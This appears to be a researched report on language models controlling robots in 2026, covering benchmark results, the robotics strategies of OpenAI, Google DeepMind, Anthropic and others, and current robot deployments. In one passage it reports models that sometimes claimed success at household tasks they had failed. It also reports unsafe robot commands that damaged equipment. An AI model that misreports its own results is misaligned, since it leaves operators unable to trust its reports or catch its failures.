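Language models got much better at controlling robots during 2026, but they still fail at many ordinary tasks. In July, the best model succeeded in 5.5% of attempts at kitchen tasks with a simulated arm. In November, the best one succeeded in 61% of attempts with a simulated humanoid and 41% with physical two-armed robots. These tests used different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but models also improved on identical tasks. They usually interpret the task correctly, but they often fail to move precisely or to work out how to handle an object, and they are very slow.

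### The July 2026 baseline

Berman and colleagues, in their July study for Anthropic, tested the arm on LIBERO, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) of 40 simulated household tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. Each model made 200 attempts under direct control. After every movement it received pictures and readings from force sensors in the gripper, but never the coordinates of an object. The main results, including those for other robots, were:

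| Robot | What the model controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | Each movement of the hand | 0 to 5.5% of attempts succeeded |
| Arm | A VLA, which it supervised | Far more successes, but fewer than the VLA had alone |
| Humanoid | Motor forces, a program or a policy it trained | No model got the robot to stand up |
| Four-legged robot | Direction and speed, with walking software | Best score of 54 out of 100 on 11 navigation tasks |

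Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%). Newer models generally got further into a task before failing, but partial progress did not reliably predict full success. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Claude Opus 4.6 but completed more tasks because it made fewer mistakes.

When controlling a physical four-legged robot, the models often misjudged its location. None could complete a loop of the office corridors using vision alone. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and steered the robot toward the door until someone stopped it.

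### Language models against trained robot policies

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The following week, an OpenAI employee posted a video of it painting the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). One video is weak evidence of reliability, but larger tests soon followed.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra and an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, attempted each task 50 times, while DeepSeek-Flash attempted each one only 10 times because of the cost. The models chose targets for the robot's hands, and ordinary geometry software calculated the joint movements, without help from a trained robot policy.

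GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 0.9% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for DeepSeek-Flash. All three used the same software, so the software alone can't explain Astra's result. Astra also ranked above all 40 robot policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The best of these, DM0.5, succeeded 19.3% of the time, but the two had very different strengths:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
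|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalization, with half the scenes randomized | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra did best on tasks where the hard part was working out what to do. It solved an equation with objects on the table in 40% of attempts, while no policy on the leaderboard ever solved it. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59% of the time. In a mahjong task, Astra could pick out the matching tile but never completed the task, while the best policy succeeded in 90% of attempts.

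Astra leads overall by only about three percentage points, and it had extra help. Zhang and colleagues gave the language models a written description of each task and how the benchmark scored it, but they did not rerun the leaderboard policies with that text.

The researchers also tested whether Astra could adapt when they interfered with the robot. They used eight scenes in which it had previously picked up an object, and gave it one attempt per scene under each kind of interference. It succeeded in six of the eight when they mirrored the camera images, four when they reversed the directions of its commands, and three when they made its movements miss their targets by an average of 10 centimetres. In one successful attempt with reversed commands, Astra noted that its estimate of forward and back had been wrong. The samples are small, but Astra could evidently sometimes correct itself from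 what it saw.

A second benchmark, RoboColiseum, has a similar pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, used it to compare four language models with the same harness: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The scores give partial credit for completed steps, so they are not success rates. The four policies in the table are leading entries from the official leaderboard:

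| Part of the benchmark | Four language models | Four leading policies |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 86–99% | 82–90% |
| Spatial reasoning | 69–83% | 47–74% |
| General manipulation | 39–47% | 63–66% |
| Coping with changed conditions | 70–80% | 68–87% |

Opus 5.5 scored 76% overall, close to the best policy's 78%, but it was far behind on manipulation, where every listed policy beat every language model. The language models could often open a door, but their best score for clearing a desktop was 20%.

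### Robot-like conditions and full access to the simulator

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, measured how much models benefit from exact object positions and restarts, which a robot in a real building doesn't have. Their benchmark has 1,156 simulated tasks for 47 robots, including arms, humanoids and flying robots. They tested coding agents, which are language models in a harness that lets them write and run programs. Each agent could choose between direct control, code control and training a policy. There were up to three settings for each task:

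- **Privileged:** The agent can read the exact state of every object and restart the simulation as often as it likes. It then submits a movement plan or a program for grading.
- **Standard:** The agent receives only what the robot's sensors measure. It usually cannot restart, but the simulation pauses while it decides what to do.
- **Realtime:** This is like Standard, except that the simulation keeps running.

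Wang and colleagues focused on 456 hard tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of eight agents, solved 34% of them in the Standard setting. On the 391 tasks that also had a Privileged version, Astra solved 77% with full access and 30% under Standard conditions, a difference of 47 percentage points due to the conditions alone.

The researchers then gave Astra parts of that access separately. In these runs on the same 391 tasks, its success rate was:

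| What Astra could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited restarts | 53% |
| All of these | 68% |

Restarts helped more than exact positions, particularly with precise movements. Astra had failed 91 tasks at a step that required precision, such as a tight fit. It solved 19% of them when it tried again without extra help, 21% with exact positions and 36% with restarts. Better cameras alone might therefore do little to help with these steps. Astra could also save the simulation just before a hard step and return to that point, but a real robot can't undo damage such as a broken glass.

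Wang and colleagues divided 427 of the hard tasks into stages to find out where attempts fail. For example, the stages of putting a tomato in a closed refrigerator are opening the door, putting the tomato inside, and closing the door. On a given task, the agents tended to fail at the same stage. In the Standard setting, the most common failure point was usually the first stage, such as opening the refrigerator. The weaker agents often didn't even touch what they needed to.

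Of the stages that agents reached across the Standard and Privileged settings, they failed at 66% of those that changed a material (such as wiping), 45% of those that moved the robot's body (such as walking), and 20% of those that operated a mechanism (such as a door). Losing full access raised the failure rate much more for some steps than for others. The rate rose from 34% in Privileged to 80% in Standard for assembling parts, but only from 23% to 35% for placing objects.

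In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to fit the front guard onto a fan. The guard had to be within 5 degrees of the correct angle, but Opus held it 36 to 39 degrees off and pushed, which moved the whole fan. In another task, the three strongest agents each put the first of three batteries in a bin, then tipped the robot over on the way to the second.

The Realtime setting was harder still. Of the 54 tasks that had both versions, Astra solved 23 in Standard and 17 in Realtime, Opus 5.5 solved 10 and 4, and Gemini 4 Argon solved 15 and 5. These tasks had moving objects or opponents, so delay affects them the most.

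Each agent attempted each test only once, and language models rather than people labelled where the attempts failed. Astra's rate would probably have been higher than 34% on the full benchmark, because Wang and colleagues left out tasks they considered easy and most of those that a related model, GPT-6 Luna, had already solved.

### A simulated humanoid

In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested newer language models by having them control a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep its notes and code. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new scene with a different room, lighting and layout.

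GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time without moving any packages on the way. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor.

Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. On the other six, it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts, or 35%. Household chores were among the hardest tasks. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. No model put any laundry in the washing machine and left it there.

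### Physical arms

Success rates in physical tests vary widely by task. In September, the evaluation company RoboCurve had GPT-6 Astra control a physical arm. According to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), the model put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. RoboCurve had already found that Claude Fable 5 could do simple tasks with physical arms, sometimes better than the open vision-language-action model MolmoAct2, according to RoboCurve's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator.

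The best evidence of progress comes from XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company. It tested two versions of Astra on the same 16 tasks, using physical two-armed robots and 30 attempts per task. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model was also the first to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt. No model had spread out the T-shirt in 143 earlier attempts.

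Some physical tests may already be too easy to separate the best models. On a robot-arm test described in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79, GPT-6.2 Sol 78 and Claude Fable 5.2 75. Artificial Analysis is adding harder tasks. But on RoboDojo's physical robots, the top language model finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

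Success rates also leave out what happens when a robot fails. Zhang and colleagues stopped their physical trials because GPT-6 Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. They therefore have no overall physical success rate.

Researchers have also tried giving models examples to learn from, with mixed results. *RoboICL* (Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra demonstrations and a memory of earlier interactions, and tested it in simulation and on three tasks with a physical arm. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated tests, a single demonstration lowered Astra's success rate from 22.9% to 17.9% when it was given in pictures and hand positions, and to 12.9% when it was given in text.

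But *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra matched or beat the best published results on most of 12 simulated test settings after studying examples. Astra probably did better there than in Zhang and colleagues' test partly because it could choose which examples to study and prepare its own guidance and helper programs. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one example with the objects in different places, so it may have copied positions that no longer applied. Even when Astra could choose its examples, how much they helped depended on how closely they matched the test.

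### Why the July and autumn results differ

Much of the improvement comes from newer models. The models that Berman and colleagues tested came out before GPT-6 Astra. On RoboDojo, Astra succeeded about 25 times as often as GPT-5.5 with the same software. XDOF's results also doubled between two versions of Astra.

Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, combines many benchmarks into one rating. The difference between two ratings gives the odds that one policy will outscore another on the same benchmark:

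odds = 10^(difference ÷ 400)

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra's rating was about 800 points above that of π0, the VLA from 2024, which gives it odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring π0. A model can outscore π0 almost every time and still fail most tasks, so a more useful measure is the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, this share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the three months to November.

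Better coding explains only part of language models' improvement at controlling robots. Models that do well on coding benchmarks usually do well with robots too, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did much better with robots than their coding scores predicted. Playground suggests developers are now training their models specifically to use robots, though it says its results can't confirm this.

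**The harness** also affects performance. In a small experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten simple tasks with their full harness. When the harness left out information about the gripper's shape and how to make contact, Astra completed seven and took twice as long. In Wang and colleagues' Embodied First Exam, Astra's success rate was 34% in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

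A higher-level interface isn't always better. In Toropov's physical trials, Astra succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easy test when it chose from preset movements based on their descriptions, but it did far better on a harder test when it controlled the robot directly.

**Pausing the simulator** between commands probably explains little of the difference for arms, because an arm can usually wait for a command. RoboDojo's simulated clock advances only when the robot moves, while the arm simulation in July kept running. Pausing matters much more when something is moving, as in the Realtime tests.

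**The choice of task** may affect success rates as much as the choice of model. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 10% of the time on one small test and 95% on another with the same arm, and most of its averages on larger benchmarks fall between those figures. The humanoid results from November don't contradict the failures in July, because none of the ten November tasks required the robot to get up from the floor.

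So the rise from 5.5% to 61% is a bad measure of progress. The comparisons on identical tasks are better, and they still show large improvements within months.

### Instructions, precision, two hands and speed

The models are best at understanding instructions, but they do so less reliably than their best scores imply. In RoboColiseum, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 99% to 86%. Poor images can lower scores much more. When Huang and colleagues added noise, blocked part of the lens and dropped some frames, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 96% to 18%.

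A model can also interpret a goal correctly but fail to work out how to handle the object. Huang and colleagues attribute most failures in RoboColiseum's general manipulation tasks to this problem. When instructed to hold a pot, Astra first approached it at awkward angles. It gripped both handles after the researchers explained how to grasp the pot.

Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, gave older models a skill library in which the simulator attached an object to the robot's arm as soon as the arm came close. The models could complete structured household tasks, but they sometimes reported success when they had failed. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found that Claude models often misread a simulated robot's surroundings and acted less safely than they did in text.

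Precision is another recurring weakness. In Huang and colleagues' trials, Astra could insert a round block into a matching hole, but it couldn't line up a phone with its charger or a network cable with its port. When it missed a coin slot, the coin landed flat on the box's lid, and the robot couldn't pick it up.

This weakness may not last long. According to Playground, the best policies made no measurable progress on precise tasks in the year to August 2026, but then the leading policy's odds of outscoring a rival rose 21-fold in three months. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score at fitting parts onto a cart also suggests real improvement, at least after practice.

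There is less evidence about two-handed work because most studies don't report its success rate separately. GPT-6 Astra could hold a different object in each hand, but Zhang and colleagues describe it failing to pass an object from one hand to the other. Controlling human-like fingers was harder still. With 20 finger joints to command on each hand, Astra couldn't get a stable grip on a bowl, even after Huang and colleagues gave it the positions of its fingers and palms. GPT-6.2 Astra's first knot shows that some two-armed tasks are now possible, but one success doesn't show that it can do them reliably.

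Language models are slow even at easy tasks. With Huang and colleagues' full harness, GPT-6 Astra averaged 32.5 minutes on simple tasks such as picking up a block of a given colour, or about two minutes per decision. On the hardest tasks with RoboDojo's physical robots, the top language model took about 30 minutes and used about $115 worth of tokens per completed task, according to Playground.

A model can get around this delay by writing or training a faster controller. Agents chose direct control in 61% of the sampled Standard attempts at the Embodied First Exam, but they used a program in 97% of attempts when the simulation kept running.

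In a simulated football match where agents had to control every joint of two humanoids, only agents that trained a policy won under Standard or Realtime conditions. When Astra had a graphics processor and training software, it trained a policy and won 10–8. Without them, it adjusted a hand-written walking program and lost 13–3.

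## What are the large AI developers doing in robotics now?

The large AI developers disagree about what kind of model should control a robot. OpenAI dissolved its separate robotics team in November 2026 because it expects its general language models to control robots, though it says it is still building a humanoid. Google DeepMind and Nvidia train specialised robot models and also use general ones. Anthropic has released a standard for connecting language models to machines. General models do surprisingly well on simulated tasks they weren't trained for, but specialised models are faster and do better on tasks they were trained on.

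### OpenAI's partnerships and its second robotics team

After closing its first robotics team in 2020, OpenAI returned to robotics as an investor. In March 2023 it led a funding round for 1X, a Norwegian humanoid company (宋, 2026, *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*). In February 2024 its start-up fund joined a $675 million round for Figure, and OpenAI also agreed to develop specialised models for Figure's humanoids (O'Brien, 2024, *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots*). Sam Altman said around that time that "what we really first needed was intelligence and cognition", which OpenAI could later adapt to the physical world.

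Figure ended the partnership in February 2025, after a year, and released its own control system, Helix. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, argued that a company has to develop a robot's AI together with its hardware. The practical difficulty, 宋 explains, is that the robot's maker sees where the robot fails, but the model's developer needs that information for the next round of training.

OpenAI was rebuilding its robotics team by November 2024, when it hired Caitlin Kalinowski, who had worked on hardware at Apple and Meta, to lead robotics and consumer hardware. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is quietly rebuilding its robotics team*, the company's job advertisements described training "general-purpose robots" through teleoperation and simulation.

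OpenAI also began collecting robot data on a large scale. 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), citing Business Insider, describes a San Francisco laboratory where about 100 people worked in three shifts, steering robot arms with 3D-printed controllers. They first put rubber ducks in cups and later folded laundry or put bread in a toaster. OpenAI planned a second laboratory in Richmond, California. Its approach was much like the one Wojciech Zaremba had said he would use at a robotics company.

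OpenAI's robotics programme kept growing for most of 2026, although Kalinowski resigned in March over the company's work with the Pentagon. In January OpenAI invited American manufacturers to offer parts such as motors and gearboxes, and planned to choose suppliers in 2027. On 31 May Altman advertised robotics jobs. *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* (Ticong, 2026) reported that OpenAI's first aim was to build robots that help skilled workers construct infrastructure, and that its long-term aim was a personal robot for everyone. Robotics openings rose from 11 in May to 27 in September, some with base salaries of up to $500,000. In October, *OpenAI Is Building A Humanoid Robot* (Parvez, 2026) reported that Altman thought the robot's brain was harder to create than its body. He wants to show the humanoid publicly in 2027.

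### Why OpenAI dissolved the team

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI confirmed to Fortune that it had dissolved the separate team. Shao reports that the researchers moved to OpenAI's main research group, and the applied robotics and hardware staff joined its Applied group. The change seems recent, because OpenAI left its booth at a major robotics conference empty that week.

OpenAI said the change would speed up its work on robots. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build on video models such as Sora. According to 宋, they planned to transfer what these models had learned about the physical world into a robot policy. Then researchers found that GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly. If that approach keeps improving, a separate team has less reason to build its own model.

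But OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs. Shao notes that it reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter and was preparing for a possible stock-market listing in early 2027. Altman had told staff to abandon "side quests", and OpenAI had already dropped Sora. According to 凤凰网, Altman had earlier considered turning robotics and consumer hardware into separate companies that could raise their own money. OpenAI didn't go ahead, partly because it might still have had to include the new companies' losses in its own accounts.

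Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true. Better general models could have made the team less necessary, while the losses gave OpenAI a reason to act quickly. The best evidence of which mattered more will be how OpenAI handles the work that a better language model can't replace, such as developing motors and hands and testing physical machines. If OpenAI keeps its data laboratories, chooses parts suppliers and gives the relocated researchers plenty of computing power for robotics, its own explanation will look right. If it closes the laboratories and moves the researchers to other work, cost will be the better explanation.

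So far there is little evidence either way. OpenAI has not published the new budget or said what will happen to the laboratories. *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer said robotics research was continuing and that 15 of the company's more than 800 open jobs were related to it. That is down from 27 in September, but OpenAI may have filled some of those jobs. A successful demonstration in 2027 wouldn't settle the question, since a fairly small team could prepare one.

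### Google DeepMind's robot models

Google DeepMind supplies models for other companies' robots, an arrangement like the one that OpenAI and Figure gave up. Its partners include the humanoid maker Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots. In July 2026 it released three models, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes:

- **Gemini Robotics 2** is a VLA that can control a whole humanoid. Earlier versions controlled only the upper body. It can make Apptronik's Apollo 2 walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it on a low shelf, or tie knots with a five-fingered hand.
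- **Gemini Robotics ER 2** is a reasoning model. It talks to people, plans tasks that last several minutes, tells the VLA what to do and checks its progress.
- **Gemini Robotics On-Device 2** is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot without an internet connection. Developers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

Only the reasoning model is widely available. Google gives the other two to selected partners.

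Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced an improved VLA in November. Google tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow and serving food with tongs. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% relative to an earlier model, depending on the type of task, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). A relative gain can hide a low success rate, so results for single tasks are more informative. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists three:

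| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

These are large improvements, but the robot still fails to sweep up rubbish about half the time, so it isn't ready to clean a home. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, Google used the new VLA to control the arms and hands, and a reasoning model to keep track of the job.

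Google has a specialised reasoning model partly for speed. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) argues that accurate spatial reasoning isn't enough, because a robot has to time its decisions to match events around it. But Google's general model Gemini 4 Argon did better than ER 2 in a test of whether people could trick a model into unsafe robot behaviour, resisting 99.5% of attempts compared with 82%. Google also uses Argon to build simulations and analyse the robots' failures. A general model may therefore replace the specialised reasoning model well before it can replace the VLA.

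### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic's main robotics product is the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a way to connect language models to machines. Anthropic released it to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (Forlini, 2026) reports that MHS works with any company's language model.

Most machines have their own programming interface, so connecting several of them can take specialists weeks or months. Anthropic says MHS reduces this to hours or minutes. It works as follows:

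1. A piece of software called a driver gives every device the same simple commands, such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature).
2. The user describes the device in ordinary language, including facts that its code may not contain, such as the weight of a robot arm.
3. The driver turns this into a reference file, which lists what the device can measure, what the model can adjust and what safety limits apply.
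4. The language model reads the file and sends commands. For jobs that are too fast for direct control, it writes a program.

In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to check how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it understood the effect of its adjustments. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

Research suggests that this kind of information can help a lot. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), Astra used a cheap robot called XLeRobot to press an elevator button. Files describing the robot's shape and cameras cut the average time by 57% in simulation. On the physical robot, files from the simulation cut it by 53%. The physical experiment did not use MHS, but the files contained similar information. It had only 12 trials of one simple task.

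For now, MHS is more useful for laboratory instruments and fixed arms than for household robots. Universal Robots plans to support it, and Doosan Robotics is testing it on Doosan arms. MHS can't improve a model's physical judgement. When foam in some protein samples caused errors, for example, researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain to Claude that the problem was physical and not a software bug.

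The safety limits may also bring legal obligations. New European machinery rules cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* points out that a file limiting an arm's speed and angles may count as such a function, and that manufacturers of high-risk machinery will no longer be able to rely only on their own declaration of safety.

Anthropic is also improving Claude's control of robots. In November it showed Claude using a robot arm to solve a Rubik's cube, unscrew a bottle cap and paint. The Chinese news site ifeng.com reports that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 64.9% of the time on the simulated RoboDojo tasks, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8% in the same set-up.

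### Nvidia, Tesla, Amazon and Chinese companies

Nvidia sells chips and software to robot makers and publishes its own robot models. The latest is GR00T 2, a world action model from November 2026. It succeeded 40% of the time on 50 tasks that it had not been trained to do on the robot being tested. Its success rate rose to 95% after about half an hour of training on a single graphics card, using five demonstrations of each task, less than three minutes of data, according to 凤凰网. Nvidia also used reinforcement learning on physical robots to improve their precision, reaching 94% for plugging in cables and 96% for chargers. Forlini reports that in August Nvidia was set to buy Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and robot software, for $13 billion.

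Tesla builds both the Optimus humanoid robot and its AI. It announced Optimus in 2021, showed a prototype in 2022, and was preparing production lines by May 2026, according to Ticong. Amazon uses specialised robots such as Vulcan in its warehouses, and its cloud business is adding MHS to Strands Robots, a software library that connects language models to machines.

Chinese robot makers are using general models while they train their own. Unitree, which makes the G1 humanoid, trained its UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 model on about 2,500 hours of data from physical robots. AgiBot, another Chinese robot maker, is developing a model called GO-3. Unitree has also connected GPT-6 to its robots. In October its founder, Wang Xingxing, showed a robot painting a picture, changing colours and washing its brush, and said that nobody had trained it for the task. Wang said his biggest mistake of the past decade or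 more was not believing in AI enough. 宋 reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models, has invested about 141 million yuan in Unitree's share offering.

### Do robots need specialised models?

Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". On this view, controlling a robot is one more use of a general model, like writing software or analysing a contract. Robots would then benefit from the research that developers fund to improve models for other purposes, and robotics companies wouldn't have to pay for it.

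The strongest support comes from RoboLab, a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks. In October, Nvidia researchers had GPT-6 Astra attempt them without any extra robot training. It succeeded 66.3% of the time when it chose movements directly, and 74.8% with a harness that recorded its actions and checked their results. The best specialised policy on the leaderboard scored 51.0%. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports a separate test in which Astra scored 57.1%, about twice the 28.0% of π0.5, the best VLA in that comparison.

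These results depend on conditions that a working robot doesn't have. In the Nvidia study, Astra took an average of 18.6 seconds to choose each movement, and the simulation could wait for it. With the better harness, each success used about 31 million tokens and cost an estimated $36.40. At that rate, 200 successes a day would cost a factory about $7,300. Costs on a physical robot could differ, and prices may fall, but this is far too expensive for moving ordinary parts.

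*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) finds that Astra competes well with trained policies on several benchmarks but falls far behind them on RoboCasa GR1, another set of simulated tasks.

Figure and other specialist companies argue that the necessary experience comes from operating robots. The MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake similarly says that companies working in factories collect data about each site that general datasets can't reproduce (summarised in O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). In line with this view, Figure plans to use up to 100,000 graphics processors to train robot models. Some of the best evidence for learning from operation comes from Physical Intelligence, whose robots became much more reliable through practice.

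The two sides' results are hard to compare because they measure different things:

| Evidence | What the test covered | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab | 120 simulated tasks, with no extra robot training | 66–75% | Speed, cost and physical reliability |
| Claude Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo | Simulated tasks for a two-armed robot | 65% | Whether it does as well on physical robots |
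| Nvidia's GR00T 2 | 50 tasks new to that robot | 40%, then 95% after five demonstrations each | Jobs that nobody has demonstrated |
| Physical Intelligence's practised models | A few jobs on physical robots | Over 90% on most | Jobs that the robot hasn't practised |

Much of the dispute is therefore about how often a robot will face a new task. A factory that packs the same parts for months can easily record five demonstrations, and the robot's speed and failure rate will matter much more after that. In a home, someone may ask for a different job every hour, and few people will want to demonstrate each one. General models have a larger advantage there, if they can also carry out the movements.

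*VICTR* (2026), a study of robots that learn from examples without retraining, comes closer to a direct comparison. In a pilot test, it gave Astra the same ten demonstrations of each task that its own system used with π0.5. Astra always identified the right objects and made sensible progress even without demonstrations. But the demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5, and the specialised policies were better at physical execution. Robotics workers interviewed by 宋 also said that general models help but are far from replacing specialised ones, though some of the interviewees presumably work for companies that sell specialised models.

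Wang, who has an interest in both approaches, says that even the best general models often get stuck in the last few millimetres of fitting parts together. For now, the most practical arrangement is for a general model to plan the job and a specialised one to move the robot, much as Google does. Companies could then buy the planning model and train only the movement model for their own robots and customers.

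This arrangement may not last, because general models are improving quickly at movement too. Fable 5.2's score on RoboDojo was more than three times that of the best specialised policy on the leaderboard in September, although the set-ups differed. Even if general models completely replace specialised policies, developers may still need recordings from physical robots to train them. OpenAI could use its data laboratory to make those recordings, or to test its general models on physical robots.

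## What work do general-purpose robots do today?

Autonomous robots do paid work in warehouses, laundries and some factories, but nearly all of them do only one job, in a place arranged for it. There is no good evidence that any robot does a variety of jobs for paying customers without someone standing by. Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. Most of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and recording training data.

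### Autonomous, scripted and teleoperated work

A robot that looks busy may be repeating a fixed routine, as most factory arms do, or a person may be steering it. In their February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain count only robots that sense, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots. Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots, but most have little autonomy.

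Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but the company says people had to steer them through many unusual situations.

Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks. For each one they took whichever robot did it best, whatever its shape, and looked at its reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new objects and places. They then gave the task one of five ratings:

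- **Early research stage:** robots have done only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, on a limited scale.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially and have proved their economic value.

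The table adds the stage of arrival that the evidence supports for each of the 11 factory, warehouse and household tasks.

| Task | Rating, February 2026 | Best evidence | Stage of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place varied items | Production | Amazon's Vulcan arm stores and retrieves stock | Paid work |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | A Figure humanoid was about 95% accurate for an hour, at a quarter of human speed | Demonstration |
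| Insert small objects such as keys | Significant limits | Robots have opened locks, but perhaps only the ones they trained on | Demonstration |
| Connect cables inside a computer | Significant limits | Robots have plugged cables into easily reached ports | Demonstration of parts |
| Assemble flat-pack furniture | Early research | A robot positioned planks while a person drove the screws | Demonstration of parts |
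| Fold laundry | Validated in lab | Robots fold towels for businesses and mixed clothes in new homes | Paid work for towels, unfamiliar places for clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Physical Intelligence's robots tidied homes outside their training data | Unfamiliar places |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Different robots have loaded dishwashers and wiped counters | Demonstration of parts |
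| Take out the trash | Significant limits | No robot had taken a bag out of an indoor bin and closed it | Demonstration of parts |
| Water plants | Significant limits | A humanoid did it, but spilled water on the floor | Demonstration |
| Cook a simple meal | Early research | Robots have grilled meat after people prepared it | Demonstration of parts |

The other three tasks mostly involve moving from place to place, which requires less precision. Underwater inspection had reached production, while food delivery and carrying people through large buildings were at the pilot stage.

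Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to handle objects and places outside the training data. A robot may need help even in a warehouse arranged to suit it. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person could, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot first.

Speed is less of an obstacle because robots can work longer hours, although they typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. A robot that works at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in about 6.7 hours.

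### Who buys humanoids

Nobody has an exact count of humanoid shipments. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000, according to Fortune (2026), while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a higher figure. Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ even more. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers.

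Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a humanoid. Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?* notes that this figure leaves out robots with two arms on a wheeled base. Other counts may include them.

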